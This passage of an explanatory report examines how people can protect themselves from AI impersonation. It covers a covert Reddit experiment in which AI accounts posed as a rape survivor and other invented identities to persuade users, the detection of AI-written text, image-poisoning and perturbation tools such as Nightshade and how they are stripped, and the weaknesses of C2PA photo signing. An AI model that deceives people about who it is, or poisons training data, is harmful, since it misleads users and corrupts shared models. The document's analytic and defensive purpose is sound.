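A bigger worry is that more than half of the posts were discarded from the analysis. If users who had changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, the AI success rates are too high. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, also object that some of the posters may have been bots, so that AI was persuading AI. That is possible, but human commenters would have met the same bots, so it explains the gap between AI and human commenters only if AI text persuaded bots more easily than human text did.

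The delta is a crude measure. Only the original poster awards it, and *Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion on the forum, points out that a yes-or-no signal almost certainly misses smaller shifts in opinion. A delta also doesn't show whether the person still held the new view a week later.

The AI accounts could also invent experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another that wrote "as a Black man" while criticising Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. They found that 42.9% claimed an identity in the first person and 64.7% appealed to personal experience. In earlier studies of the forum, most human counterarguments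 made no claim to authority.

Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 46.1% of the comments targeted the other person's identity, but this figure is probably too high, because their examples include comments that merely mention teenagers or American tourists. The archive doesn't record which condition produced each comment, so nobody can use it to check whether the personalised replies contained more lies, or how many deltas the comments with invented experiences received.

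### Objections, defence and outcome

The moderators' main objection was that nobody had agreed to take part. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators would have refused permission if asked. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen", quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on users trusting that they are talking to people.

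The researchers replied that telling users would have made the study impossible, that people come to this forum to hear arguments against their views, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said they had checked every comment for harm, but they evidently approved one that falsely claimed to be from a rape survivor. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data. That kind of test can't show how people react in a live argument, which the Zurich team wanted to know, but the team still needed the users' consent, however valuable the answer.

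The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plans in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. The moderators say the team later replaced the planned arguments about values with personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

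The committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication because it considered the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands against the university and the researchers. The researchers then decided not to publish, apologised, and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The university has not released their names, citing privacy.

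The researchers say in their summary that no user ever raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forum's rules normally discourage such accusations. The moderators had to explain in their announcement that users could discuss the fake accounts without breaking the rules. Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Alpert and Adams, and told Research Live that it had identified most of them before the disclosure. It may have relied on the accounts' behavior rather than the text of their comments.

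### Sounding like a user of the forum

Software can often recognise AI-written posts that look normal to people. For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, write replies in the style of users on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They then trained a classifier to tell those replies from human ones, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

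When the models received only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Adding ten examples of the user's earlier replies lowered its accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant older posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning had mixed effects and sometimes made the text easier to detect. Even after the researchers combined the best methods and selected the most human-looking of 20 drafts, the classifier was still right 70–80% of the time. Emotional tone was one of the most persistent signs that a model had written the text.

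The replies hardest to detect also tended to differ more in meaning from what the real user had written. The models had become better at sounding like people on the platform, but not at predicting what a particular user would say.

A classifier with 80% accuracy is of limited use to a platform when few replies are AI-written. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are AI-written and the classifier correctly labels about 80% of each kind. It would flag 40 of the AI-written replies and 190 of the 950 human ones, so most of the flagged replies would be written by people.

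People may be worse than software at detecting AI-written text. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants saw a real Reddit conversation beside an AI-written one and had to pick the real one. Pagan and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people can mistake AI-written conversations for human ones.

Tests from 2026 still find differences between AI-written and human-written text. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) reports persistent signs of AI authorship in replies written for X, although it used simple methods to generate them. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) tailored texts to groups and platforms, and detectors caught 72% of the well-personalised texts and 80% of those that weren't personalised.

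Detection has meanwhile improved a lot. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, simply asked general-purpose models whether a person or an AI had written a document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Those documents averaged 751 words, however, and a one-sentence reply on X gives a detector far less evidence. A watermark in the text could help, but only if the model's developer had added one.

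### Sounding like Marta

A comment can pass as a Reddit user's without resembling any particular user's writing. To impersonate Marta, a model has to reproduce her writing habits, which appears to be much harder.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well six models available in January 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers with consistent styles. Another model turned each text into a list of numbers representing its style. The researchers calculated the distance between two texts as 1 minus the similarity measure that LAION used to match captions with images. Reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation counted as successful if it came within 0.26 of the reviewer's real text.

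Most of the models usually failed to imitate the reviewers. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it copied whole phrases and sentences from the sample, far more than human writers repeat themselves. Reviewers with the most uniform style were the easiest to imitate.

More determined attackers may do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which the best attack fooled authorship-checking software 78% of the time. They also cite experiments in which human readers didn't notice an imitation. A friend who gets a two-line message from "Marta" won't measure its style and may be convinced by a correct mention of her beach holiday, which anyone can find in her public posts.

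Some models can already recognise certain people's writing. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by Redditors who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Without web access or a list of candidates, the model named the right username for 69% of the comments. This shows that a prolific user's writing can leave a lasting trace in a model, though recognising a style isn't the same as reproducing it. Someone who posts rarely is much safer. A related model, Opus 5.5, identified none of the accounts with no earlier activity in the relevant forum.

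## Glaze, Nightshade and similar tools: altering photos before posting them

If Marta deletes her old posts or makes her account private, fewer people will see her pictures, which she may not want. Instead, before posting a picture, she could use software to add a protective perturbation, a faint change meant to interfere with generative models. The best-known tools of this kind, Glaze and Nightshade, had together been downloaded almost nine million times by mid-2025, according to the University of Cambridge. Both were made for artists, while tools such as Anti-DreamBooth are meant for photos of faces.

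### Finding a small change with a large effect

The software finds the perturbation by solving an optimisation problem. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, write the problem for faces roughly like this:

maximise D(M(x), M(x + δ)) over δ, with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the photo as a list of numbers, δ is the change, and M(x) is what a model produces from the photo. D measures how different two results are, and ε is the largest change allowed to any single number. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so with ε = 4, a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124.

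Such small changes can add up to a large change in a model's output because there are so many of them. Suppose the output were just a weighted sum of the 786,432 numbers in a 512 by 512 colour picture, and every weight were either 0.001 or −0.001. Changing each number by 4 in a random direction would typically shift the sum by about 3.5, because most of the changes would cancel out. If each change had the same sign as its weight, all of them would increase the sum, by a total of about 3,146.

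Real models are more complicated, so the software searches for good directions step by step. It calculates which way to change each number to increase D, takes a small step that way, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. It needs a model to test against, and the choice is usually a guess about which one a stranger will use.

### Glaze, Nightshade and Anti-DreamBooth

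Glaze is meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model to imitate an artist's style. As *Glaze* (2023) explains, the tool picks a very different style, makes a copy of the artwork in that style, and then solves

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))) over δ, with |δ| < p

T is the other style and Ω(x, T) is the copy. Φ turns a picture into the list of features a generator works with, Dist is the distance between two such lists, and p limits how visible the change is. Because the copy shows the same scene as the original, their lists differ mainly in style, so most of the permitted change goes into style rather than the objects in the picture. A model trained on the altered artworks learns a style somewhere between the artist's own and T.

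Nightshade alters images in nearly the same way as Glaze, but it shifts their features toward those of a different subject. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dog photo whose features resemble those of a cat. The photo still looks like a dog and keeps its caption, so a developer who scrapes it has no obvious reason to discard it. If the training data contains enough of these photos, the base model draws cats when users ask for dogs. Unlike Glaze, which protects one artist's work, Nightshade damages the model for everyone who uses it.

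About 100 altered pictures were enough in the researchers' tests, but they had trained one fairly small model from scratch and updated three existing models with only 100,000 new pictures each. In the small model, the number needed was about 2% of the ordinary pictures related to the subject. LAION-Aesthetic, a 600-million-picture subset of LAION-5B, has about 5.1 million pictures related to the word "face". At the same ratio, corrupting that subject would take about 102,000 altered photos. Marta's single photo would have almost no effect on such a model, and Nightshade wouldn't protect her face in particular.

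*Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) alters photos to protect them against DreamBooth, a method of fine-tuning a model on a few pictures of one person. It repeatedly fine-tunes a trial model and adjusts the photos to increase the model's noise-prediction loss, which normal training reduces. In a test on 50 people with four photos each, face-recognition software scored the match between the generated and real faces at 0.63 without protection and 0.33 with it. The share of outputs with no detectable face rose from 7% to 63%. The protection also worked against fine-tuning with LoRA.

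Those results apply only when all four photos are protected. With one unprotected photo among the four, the match rose to 0.43, and with three it was 0.61, almost as high as with no protection. If Marta's friends have already posted ordinary photos of her, altering her next one will achieve little. Artists may be able to leave more of their pictures unprotected. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures had been through Glaze, artists still rated the protection successful 87% of the time.

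A larger change protects better but is easier to see. When Le and colleagues tripled their limit on the change, the match fell from 0.33 to 0.15, but the photo's quality also fell considerably. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed for *Glaze* were willing to post pictures altered at its normal strength, and about a third would accept changes that anyone could see.

### Independent tests of the art tools

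In *Glaze*'s own tests, artists rated the protection successful more than 93% of the time. But in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that if protected pictures were first treated with widely available software, the best imitations were about as good as those made from unprotected art. They fine-tuned a model on 18 pictures by each of 10 artists, protected with Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth or a similar tool called Mist. Online workers then compared the imitations with ones made from unprotected pictures.

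Even before researchers tried to defeat Glaze, it lost much of its effect when they used a different standard fine-tuning program from the one its developers had tested. This is a serious weakness, since an artist can't choose which program a forger uses.

The two studies also used different judges. The artists in the *Glaze* study could count an ugly imitation as a success for the tool, even if it was recognisably in the right style. Hönig and colleagues relied on people without art training, partly because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to help expose the tools' limits. Those judges may miss flaws that a painter would notice, but many art buyers may miss them too. Glaze's developers responded to the Hönig study with version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods used in that study.

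In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built software that detects protected pictures and removes the perturbation. It detected 99.98% of pictures altered with Nightshade and didn't wrongly flag any unaltered ones. Anyone can run the protection tools, so the researchers could make as many examples to learn from as they wanted. The perturbations also tend to be more regular than the pictures they are added to, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025).

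A developer could use such a detector to leave protected pictures out of the training data, which is what many artists want. The same software also lets the developer remove the protection and train on the pictures.

LightShed was built specifically to remove protective perturbations, but Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, found that ordinary image models can remove them without any adaptation. In eight case studies, these models defeated six kinds of protection, including ones for faces and artworks, and they outperformed specialised removal methods in all four comparisons. The researchers also designed protections to resist this attack, but those failed too. Larger and more advanced models were generally better at removing perturbations, so protection may weaken as image models improve, even if nobody is trying to break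 it.

### What happens to a protected portrait online

A protected photo can lose its protection even if no one attacks it. Platforms compress pictures and phones resize them, and both change the faint details that hold the perturbation. To test this, Sun and colleagues made fakes from protected and unprotected versions of 100 portraits and measured how similar the two fakes of each portrait looked. A score of 1 means the fakes are identical, so a low score means the protection disrupted the fake.

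| Tool | Type of fake | Protected photo | Protected photo after compression and shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-RAP | Edited photo | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| FaceLock | Edited photo | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Anti-Forgery | Edited photo | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| FaceShield | Edited photo | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Silencer-I | Talking-face video | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| PhotoGuard | Talking-face video | 0.54 | 0.65 |

DF-RAP's developers designed it to survive compression on social networks, and it worked fairly well after compression alone, but it lost most of its effect when the photo was compressed and then resized. FaceLock kept much more of its effect. FaceShield had little effect by this measure even before the photo was compressed or resized, so it had less effect to lose. The scores don't measure whether the fakes would fool anyone, since a picture can differ from another in many places and still be convincing.

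Tang and Bharati (2026) conclude more optimistically in *PREEMPT* that routine processing is generally not enough to cancel a protection. But they tested this by comparing the processed photos with the originals, which shows that traces of the perturbation survive. They didn't have a model edit the processed photos to see whether those traces still protect them. The protection had a clear effect when InstructPix2Pix, an early instruction-based editor, altered protected photos that had not been compressed or resized. The edited versions had a similarity to the original of only 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.73 when the photos were edited without protection.

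### Edits that follow the instruction more closely

Protecting a photo can even help someone edit it. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit photos from a collection of about 8,000, with and without PhotoGuard protection. Software scored how well each result matched the written instruction. Depending on the instruction and the scoring method, the edit of the protected photo matched at least as well as the edit of the unprotected one in 54% to 68% of cases. For changes of artistic style, the share was 68% to 78% with PhotoGuard and 54% to 57% with Glaze and Mist.

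According to the researchers, a diffusion model treats the perturbation as noise. The model replaces noisy areas with new content guided by the instruction, so it can change more of a noisier photo to match what the user asked for.

The figures for Glaze and Mist are close to what chance would produce, and neither tool was designed mainly for this kind of editing. An edit can also match the instruction better without preserving the person's face. Some of the instructions had nothing to do with the photo, such as turning a girl at a cabin into two cats on a couch, and a model can follow those best by ignoring the photo. For Marta, an edit that shows the requested scene with somebody else's face would mean the protection worked.

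### Why time favours the collector

Glaze's developers can release a better version, but they can't update pictures that strangers have already copied. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues made this general argument against such tools in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). They studied Fawkes and LowKey, which alter photos so that a face-recognition system trained on them later fails to recognise the person.

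The researchers describe a game played in rounds. In each round, users alter their new photos with the tools available at the time and post them. The collector saves the photos and chooses a training method later. If somebody discovers how to resist the tools from the first four rounds during the fifth, the collector can go back to those older photos and ignore the newer ones. Faces change slowly, so the old photos are still useful.

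The collector needs only one method that works, so Marta's photo would have to defeat every future one. If the alterations to her photo have an 80% chance of working against each new generation of models, independently of the others, the chance that they work against five generations in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The history of Fawkes fits this argument. Its first version, released in July 2020, worked only against the recognition model it targeted. An update in April 2021 worked against several more, but not against MagFace, a model published the month before. The update also couldn't protect people who had already used the first version. One recognition system made errors 100% of the time when all of a person's photos had the new protection, but only 6% of the time when half had the old protection instead.

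Collectors can defeat this protection right away by training a recognition model on photos altered with the public tools. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this, the model identified people who used those tools about as accurately as it identified everyone else. A single unprotected photo of someone could also greatly weaken the protection. The researchers concluded that people need laws against invasive face recognition rather than better ways to alter photos.

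*Glaze* argues that a weakened style cloak can still protect art by leaving visible flaws in an imitation, whereas a weakened perturbation may fail completely against face recognition, which either names the right person or doesn't. When the developers tried the same kind of training against Glaze, artists still rated the protection successful more than 88% of the time. The argument was reasonable in 2023, but Hönig and colleagues defeated the tool the following year with methods that already existed when it came out. *Glaze* concedes that the tool won't be future-proof and presents it as temporary help while laws catch up.

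Time helps artists a little more than it helps Marta, whose face will stay much the same for decades. More than 81% of the artists surveyed said their style had changed during their careers, and half of those were less worried about someone copying their old work.

### How the defenders respond

A tool that can be beaten may still be useful if beating it takes enough effort. Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a deterrent against developers who ignore opt-outs. If scraped pictures might damage a model, a developer has a reason to leave them alone or pay for careful checks. LightShed weakens this argument by making the checks more reliable, though developers still have to run them on everything they scrape. The deterrent is weaker against someone making a single fake, who may be able to clean the photo with an ordinary image model.

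Another response is to prepare the perturbation for processing in advance. Developers can choose a change that works well on average over many transformations:

maximise the average over t of L(F(t(x + δ)), F(x)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping*, tested 30 transformations, such as compression, and found that preparing a photo's protection for one often doesn't help with another. In one case, the fake's similarity to the real person was about 0.3 after transformations from the family used in preparation, but 0.52 or higher after those from a different family, which was no better than with no protection. Their software learns which transformations to prepare for with each photo, which raised average robustness by 26% over earlier methods. But it assumes full access to the face-swapping model, and it can't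 prepare for methods that don't exist yet.

*Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (Li, Zong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect when someone has removed a photo's protection. The method hides a message in the photo along with the perturbation. Removing the perturbation damages the message, so an online image service that checks the message can refuse the photo. The researchers report a 100% protection success rate, but only where the service runs this check. They acknowledge that someone who runs a model at home can skip it.

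The message also has to be fragile, so ordinary compression by a social network could break it. The service would then refuse the photo even if Marta herself uploaded it. It would also need a policy for the billions of photos that never had a message.

### Where a perturbation might still help

Perturbations seem most promising against someone who feeds the photo unchanged into a known model. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VETO* with FLUX.2, a recent image editor whose parameters are public. The editor uses a mechanism called attention to find details, such as an eye, in the reference photo. Their method spreads this attention widely over the photo, so the model has trouble picking out the right details.

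The test used invented people and had 300 editing tasks, many of them defamatory or violent. Without protection, 81% of the edits succeeded. Protection that changed each colour value by at most 4 out of 255 reduced this to 3.33%. An edit counted as a failure if it lost the person's identity or had obvious flaws. The protection also worked against modified versions of FLUX.2, but against FIBO-Edit, a different editor, it required larger changes and more edits succeeded.

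VETO needs the editor's parameters, so it can't be tailored to a commercial model that keeps them secret. Grebe and colleagues argue that photo owners most need protection from public models, because a hosted service can refuse harmful requests, while nobody supervises a model on a private computer. Grok's record suggests that hosted services don't always refuse. *DiE-VL* (2026) aims to protect a photo against several editors with a single alteration that survives compression and resizing, but only if those editors use the same component to interpret pictures and instructions.

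A classmate who wants a fake of Marta today probably won't wait five years for a better model, and may not think to clean the photo if the first attempt fails. A perturbation could stop that classmate, especially if few other pictures of her are online. It would help much less against a determined stalker or a company that stores photos for years. Le and colleagues suggest that social networks could protect all their users' photos, which would leave fewer unprotected. A network could also apply the perturbation after its own compression, although later copies might be compressed again.

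Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that these tools can leave people worse off if they post photos they would otherwise have kept private. Marta should therefore use these tools only on photos she would be willing to post unaltered.

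## The Nikon Z6 III and the 78 Days archive: signing photos and registering them on a blockchain

Protective perturbations try to make a photo less useful to a generative model. Signing doesn't change the picture, and a stranger can copy it as easily as before, but it lets Marta show other people which version is genuine. On 27 August 2025 Nikon added signing to its Z6 III camera, through a service aimed mainly at news organisations and others who need trustworthy pictures. Eight days later Nikon confirmed that the camera could sign pictures it should not have signed.

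### From the shutter to the signed record

The Z6 III used Content Credentials, the standard for signed provenance records. The standard's developer, C2PA, is a coalition whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. *Content Credentials* (Wersényi and Koech, 2026) describes the parts of a record and how they fit together.

Suppose Marta's beach photo comes from a camera with this feature. The camera first computes a hash of the image data. It then writes several short statements, which C2PA calls assertions. One contains the hash, and others might give the camera model, the time and the place. Next, the camera lists the hashes of all the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key:

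h = H(image data)

claim = H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ), where a₁ contains h

signature = Sign(secret key, claim)

Here H is the hash function and a₁ to aₙ are the assertions. The assertions, the claim and the signature form a manifest, which the camera stores in the photo's file. The single signature protects the image, the assertions and the claim. If somebody alters a pixel, the image no longer matches h. If they replace h as well, a₁ no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature is no longer valid.

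People can trust the key because an approved authority issues a certificate vouching that the key belongs to a certain product or company. heise online's *Photo news* compares these certificates with the ones behind the padlock in a web browser. A separate time-stamping service can sign the hash of the claim together with the current time, so the recorded time doesn't depend on the camera's clock.

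If Marta crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a second manifest. It contains a hash of the cropped image, a note that the program cropped it, and a link to the camera's manifest. The program signs the new manifest with its own key. After several edits, the file can contain a series of manifests.

To check a photo, software recomputes the image's hash, compares it with the recorded one, verifies the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. It should also find out whether the certificate has been revoked.

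The name on the certificate is usually not Marta's. C2PA now allows only hardware and software to sign manifests, according to the International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for the news industry (IPTC, 2026). A publisher that wants its own name in the record adds an identity statement with a second certificate, which costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year. A newsroom can afford this, but it is a lot for someone posting holiday pictures.

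### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed particular bytes, and that those bytes haven't changed since. It doesn't show that the picture is of a real event. A camera will sign a photo of actors pretending to fight, or of a screen displaying an AI-generated image. People can also post a genuine signed photo of a flood with the wrong year and town.

Camera makers can make some of these tricks harder. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, a service for individual photographers, can check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat picture on a screen. As of December 2026, it works only for still photos. The actors would still pass the check because they are three-dimensional.

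Edited photos have another weakness. Someone who receives Marta's cropped picture can't recompute the hash in the camera's manifest without the original pixels. They can verify that the camera signed some photo, but they have to trust the editing program's statement that cropping was the only change.

### How the Z6 III came to sign an AI image

Adam Horshack, the photographer who found the flaw, first got a certified Z6 III to sign a picture from a camera without a certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains that the Z6 III has a function that combines several images, and that it signed the result even when part of it came from elsewhere. Within weeks, Horshack also got a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems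 Alone* (2025), this was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photo of a screen. Checking for flat subjects in front of the lens would therefore not have been enough, because the picture never passed through the lens.

The camera signed the image data without establishing where they came from, so Horshack did not have to break any cryptography. The hash matched the image, the key was genuine, and the certificate came from a trusted issuer. The makers of any signing device have to check for this weakness in every function that imports, merges or reprocesses pictures, because someone else could exploit a single one they miss.

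Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued, including those of honest photographers. The flaw had been there since the service launched, so Nikon couldn't pick a date before which the signatures were safe.

Even revocation didn't fully work. The suspension stopped new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. PetaPixel also reports that the available verification tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default, so Horshack's fakes continued to pass. The fakes failed when he forced the tools to check. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic, and said he thought Nikon had done everything it could.

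The developers' default is understandable, since checking for revocation generally requires contacting the issuer over the internet, which takes time and fails when there is no connection. But without the check, a revoked certificate looks the same as a good one.

Nikon's service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). In October, Nikon released new software for the Z6 III. The changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) involve lenses, exposure and menu names, but don't include a repair to signing. Canon, Leica and Sony also support the standard, as do Google's Pixel phones, so the case doesn't show that every signing camera is unsafe.

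*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a security analysis that C2PA's specifications fall short of their own goals and aren't yet fit for journalism or legal evidence. Krawetz isn't neutral, because he has developed a rival signing system, but that doesn't make the analysis wrong. Responding to such concerns in general, IPTC says newer versions have fixed early problems, for instance by requiring secure timestamps, and points to reviews by NIST and the security agencies of five countries. Those reviews are reassuring about the general approach, but the U.S. Department of Defense still called the field "nascent and rapidly evolving" in guidance published in January 2025.

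### Why credentials disappear on upload

When Marta uploads a photo, the site usually decodes it, shrinks it, compresses it again, and saves versions for different screens. People see one of these versions instead of the file she sent. The manifest is extra data alongside the picture, and it is lost unless somebody has programmed the site to keep it. Many sites delete such data on purpose because it can include where a photo was taken.

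For every resized version it saves, the site has to verify the old manifest, write a new one that records the resizing, and sign it. If it only copied the old manifest into the new file, a checker would report that the picture had changed, because the manifest's hash belongs to the original image data. Tech Policy Press's *What it now takes to establish a fact* reports that people at a workshop in June found the standard difficult to use in practice, since it affects every step between the camera and the reader.

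Some sites show a photo's credentials but don't preserve them. LinkedIn reads the credentials and puts a small "cr" symbol on the picture, which viewers can click for details. But IPTC notes that the displayed image no longer contains the manifest, so viewers can't download the image and check it with their own software, and have to rely on LinkedIn's result.

A forger can also delete the manifest. C2PA acknowledges that its design reveals tampering but does not protect against complete removal. Someone who wants to use a doctored version of Marta's photo does not need to forge her camera's signature, because an unsigned picture looks normal.

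IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports a mid-2026 crawl of news sites in which only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a manifest. Thirteen manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one had a hash that no longer matched the image, probably because a delivery network had recompressed the file. OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. None of the signers is a camera maker, and the only one with a link to the news business was IPTC, which ran the crawl.

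The crawl doesn't show how many credentials were lost, because an image whose manifest a website deleted looks the same as one that never had a manifest. Both explanations probably matter, since few cameras sign photos and few publishing systems preserve the credentials. The research organisation RAND has warned, in *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, against claiming too much for this kind of record, and the crawl's numbers seem to support that warning.

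IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be reason enough to suspect a picture. A made-up example shows how far away that is. Suppose there are 10,000 genuine photos and 100 fakes, and that 22 of the genuine photos and none of the fakes have credentials. The chance that a random picture is fake is 100/10,100, or 0.990%. If the picture turns out to have no credentials, that chance barely rises, to 100/10,078, or 0.992%.

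If 9,000 of the genuine photos had credentials, 100 of the 1,100 unsigned pictures would be fake, or about 9%. A missing credential would then be a useful warning for a news editor, but the other 1,000 unsigned pictures would still be genuine, and the people who took them might have an old phone or a good reason not to sign.

Supporters have a better case where the recipient can insist on a signed original. In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, Ibrahim (2026) gives the example of car accident insurance claims, which software increasingly helps to decide. An insurer could require customers to use a signing app and send the file directly, so that no social network could strip the signature. Ibrahim is an executive at Truepic, which sells this technology, but he concedes that it is no "silver bullet". His argument doesn't apply to Marta's problem, because people who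 forward a fake of her won't insist on a signed original first.

### Finding a lost record again

C2PA deals with stripped metadata by keeping a second copy of the manifest in an online database and linking the picture back to it. The link can be an invisible watermark, which hides an identifying number in the pixels, or a fingerprint of how the picture looks, such as a perceptual hash. Both can survive cropping, colour changes and screenshots.

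If Marta's beach photo had such a link, a friend who received a screenshot could use a checking tool to find the record and see the original photo. The friend might then notice that Marta was wearing a coat in it.

Neither method gives a certain match. If two unrelated pictures had a one-in-a-million chance of having similar fingerprints, a search of 100 million photos would return about 100 wrong matches on average. IPTC recommends keeping a small copy of each original in the database so that people can compare it by eye with the picture they are checking.

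If a watermarking method is public, people can work out how to remove the mark, so companies keep their methods secret. A checking tool then has to query each company's service in turn. Adobe has published a watermark called TrustMark that anyone can use, but IPTC says it protects only against accidental loss. The databases also need funding.

This helps only with pictures derived from a registered photo. If a stranger feeds the beach photo to an image generator and asks for a picture of Marta in a nightclub, most of the pixels are new. The watermark may not survive, and the beach photo's fingerprint won't match the new picture. The original record would still exist, but nothing in the fake would lead to it.

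### What signing reveals

C2PA (2025) describes its system as opt-in and designed to respect privacy, but a record of a photo's history also records somebody's activities. According to World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a manifest can include exact locations, times, equipment and details about the creator. The group points out that C2PA's own study of possible harms mentions loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

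The standard lets people remove only some kinds of entries from an earlier manifest, and World Privacy Forum quotes C2PA's warning that removed information "may still be accessible" in some cases. IPTC adds that many tools don't support removal properly yet, so it advises publishers to delete all existing records from a picture and add a new one containing only what they are willing to reveal. This protects a source, but readers can no longer follow the record back to the camera and must trust the publisher.

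In August 2026, Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, retold a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker uses editing software that signs her work because her distributors require it. When she installed the software, she entered her name, email address and country. Later she wants to send reporters footage of a company's wrongdoing anonymously, but the software's records could identify her. She had technically opted in, but for a different purpose, and she probably hadn't thought about it since.

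Marta is unlikely to need protection from a company, but a record with her home's location could help a stalker. Signing also takes away her ability to deny that a photo is real, because if somebody steals a private picture with a valid signature, everyone who receives it can verify it.

### "Do not train" entries

Content Credentials can also state how the owner wants others to use a file. The entry comes from a companion group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, and has separate settings for data mining, training generative models, training other models, and using the file as input to a trained model. Marta could refuse all of these uses. Because the entry is part of the signed record, nobody can change "not allowed" to "allowed" without detection.

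Nothing in the file enforces the answer. A scraper has to look for the entry and choose to obey it, as with robots.txt. If a social network strips the manifest from Marta's photo on upload, even a scraper that would have respected her wishes never receives them. The entry also won't stop a classmate who takes a screenshot to make a fake, because the classmate won't read the metadata.

The entry may still matter in law. EU copyright rules let rights holders exclude their works from much commercial data mining if they say so in a machine-readable way. IPTC reports that the European Commission was assessing whether to accept this entry as one of the valid formats, with a final list due in late 2026. If it is accepted, Marta could use a signed copy as evidence that a company should have known about the reservation. However, copyright in a photo normally belongs to the person who took it, so if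 a friend took the beach picture, the friend would have to make the reservation.

### 78 Days: what a blockchain adds

A signature doesn't help much if the signer can later replace the record, or if the company that kept the record closes. Some archivists have therefore registered photos on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and extend in blocks. Each block includes the hash of the one before it:

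Bₙ = H(new entriesₙ, Bₙ₋₁)

If someone changes an entry in block 50, that block's hash changes and no longer matches the one recorded in block 51. Correcting the record in block 51 changes that block's hash too, which causes the same mismatch in block 52, and so on to the end of the chain. The other computers still have the old version and would reject the new one, unless one person or group controls enough of the network to overrule them.

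Starling Lab, a research centre founded by Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, tried this with the news agency Reuters during the US presidential transition of 2020–21. Their archive, *78 Days*, is named after the time between the election on 3 November and the inauguration on 20 January. Reuters photographers used equipment that recorded authenticated details of the time and place they were working. The team registered hashes on a public ledger and stored the pictures on a decentralised network. C2PA didn't yet exist, so the project partly tested ideas that later became part of the standard.

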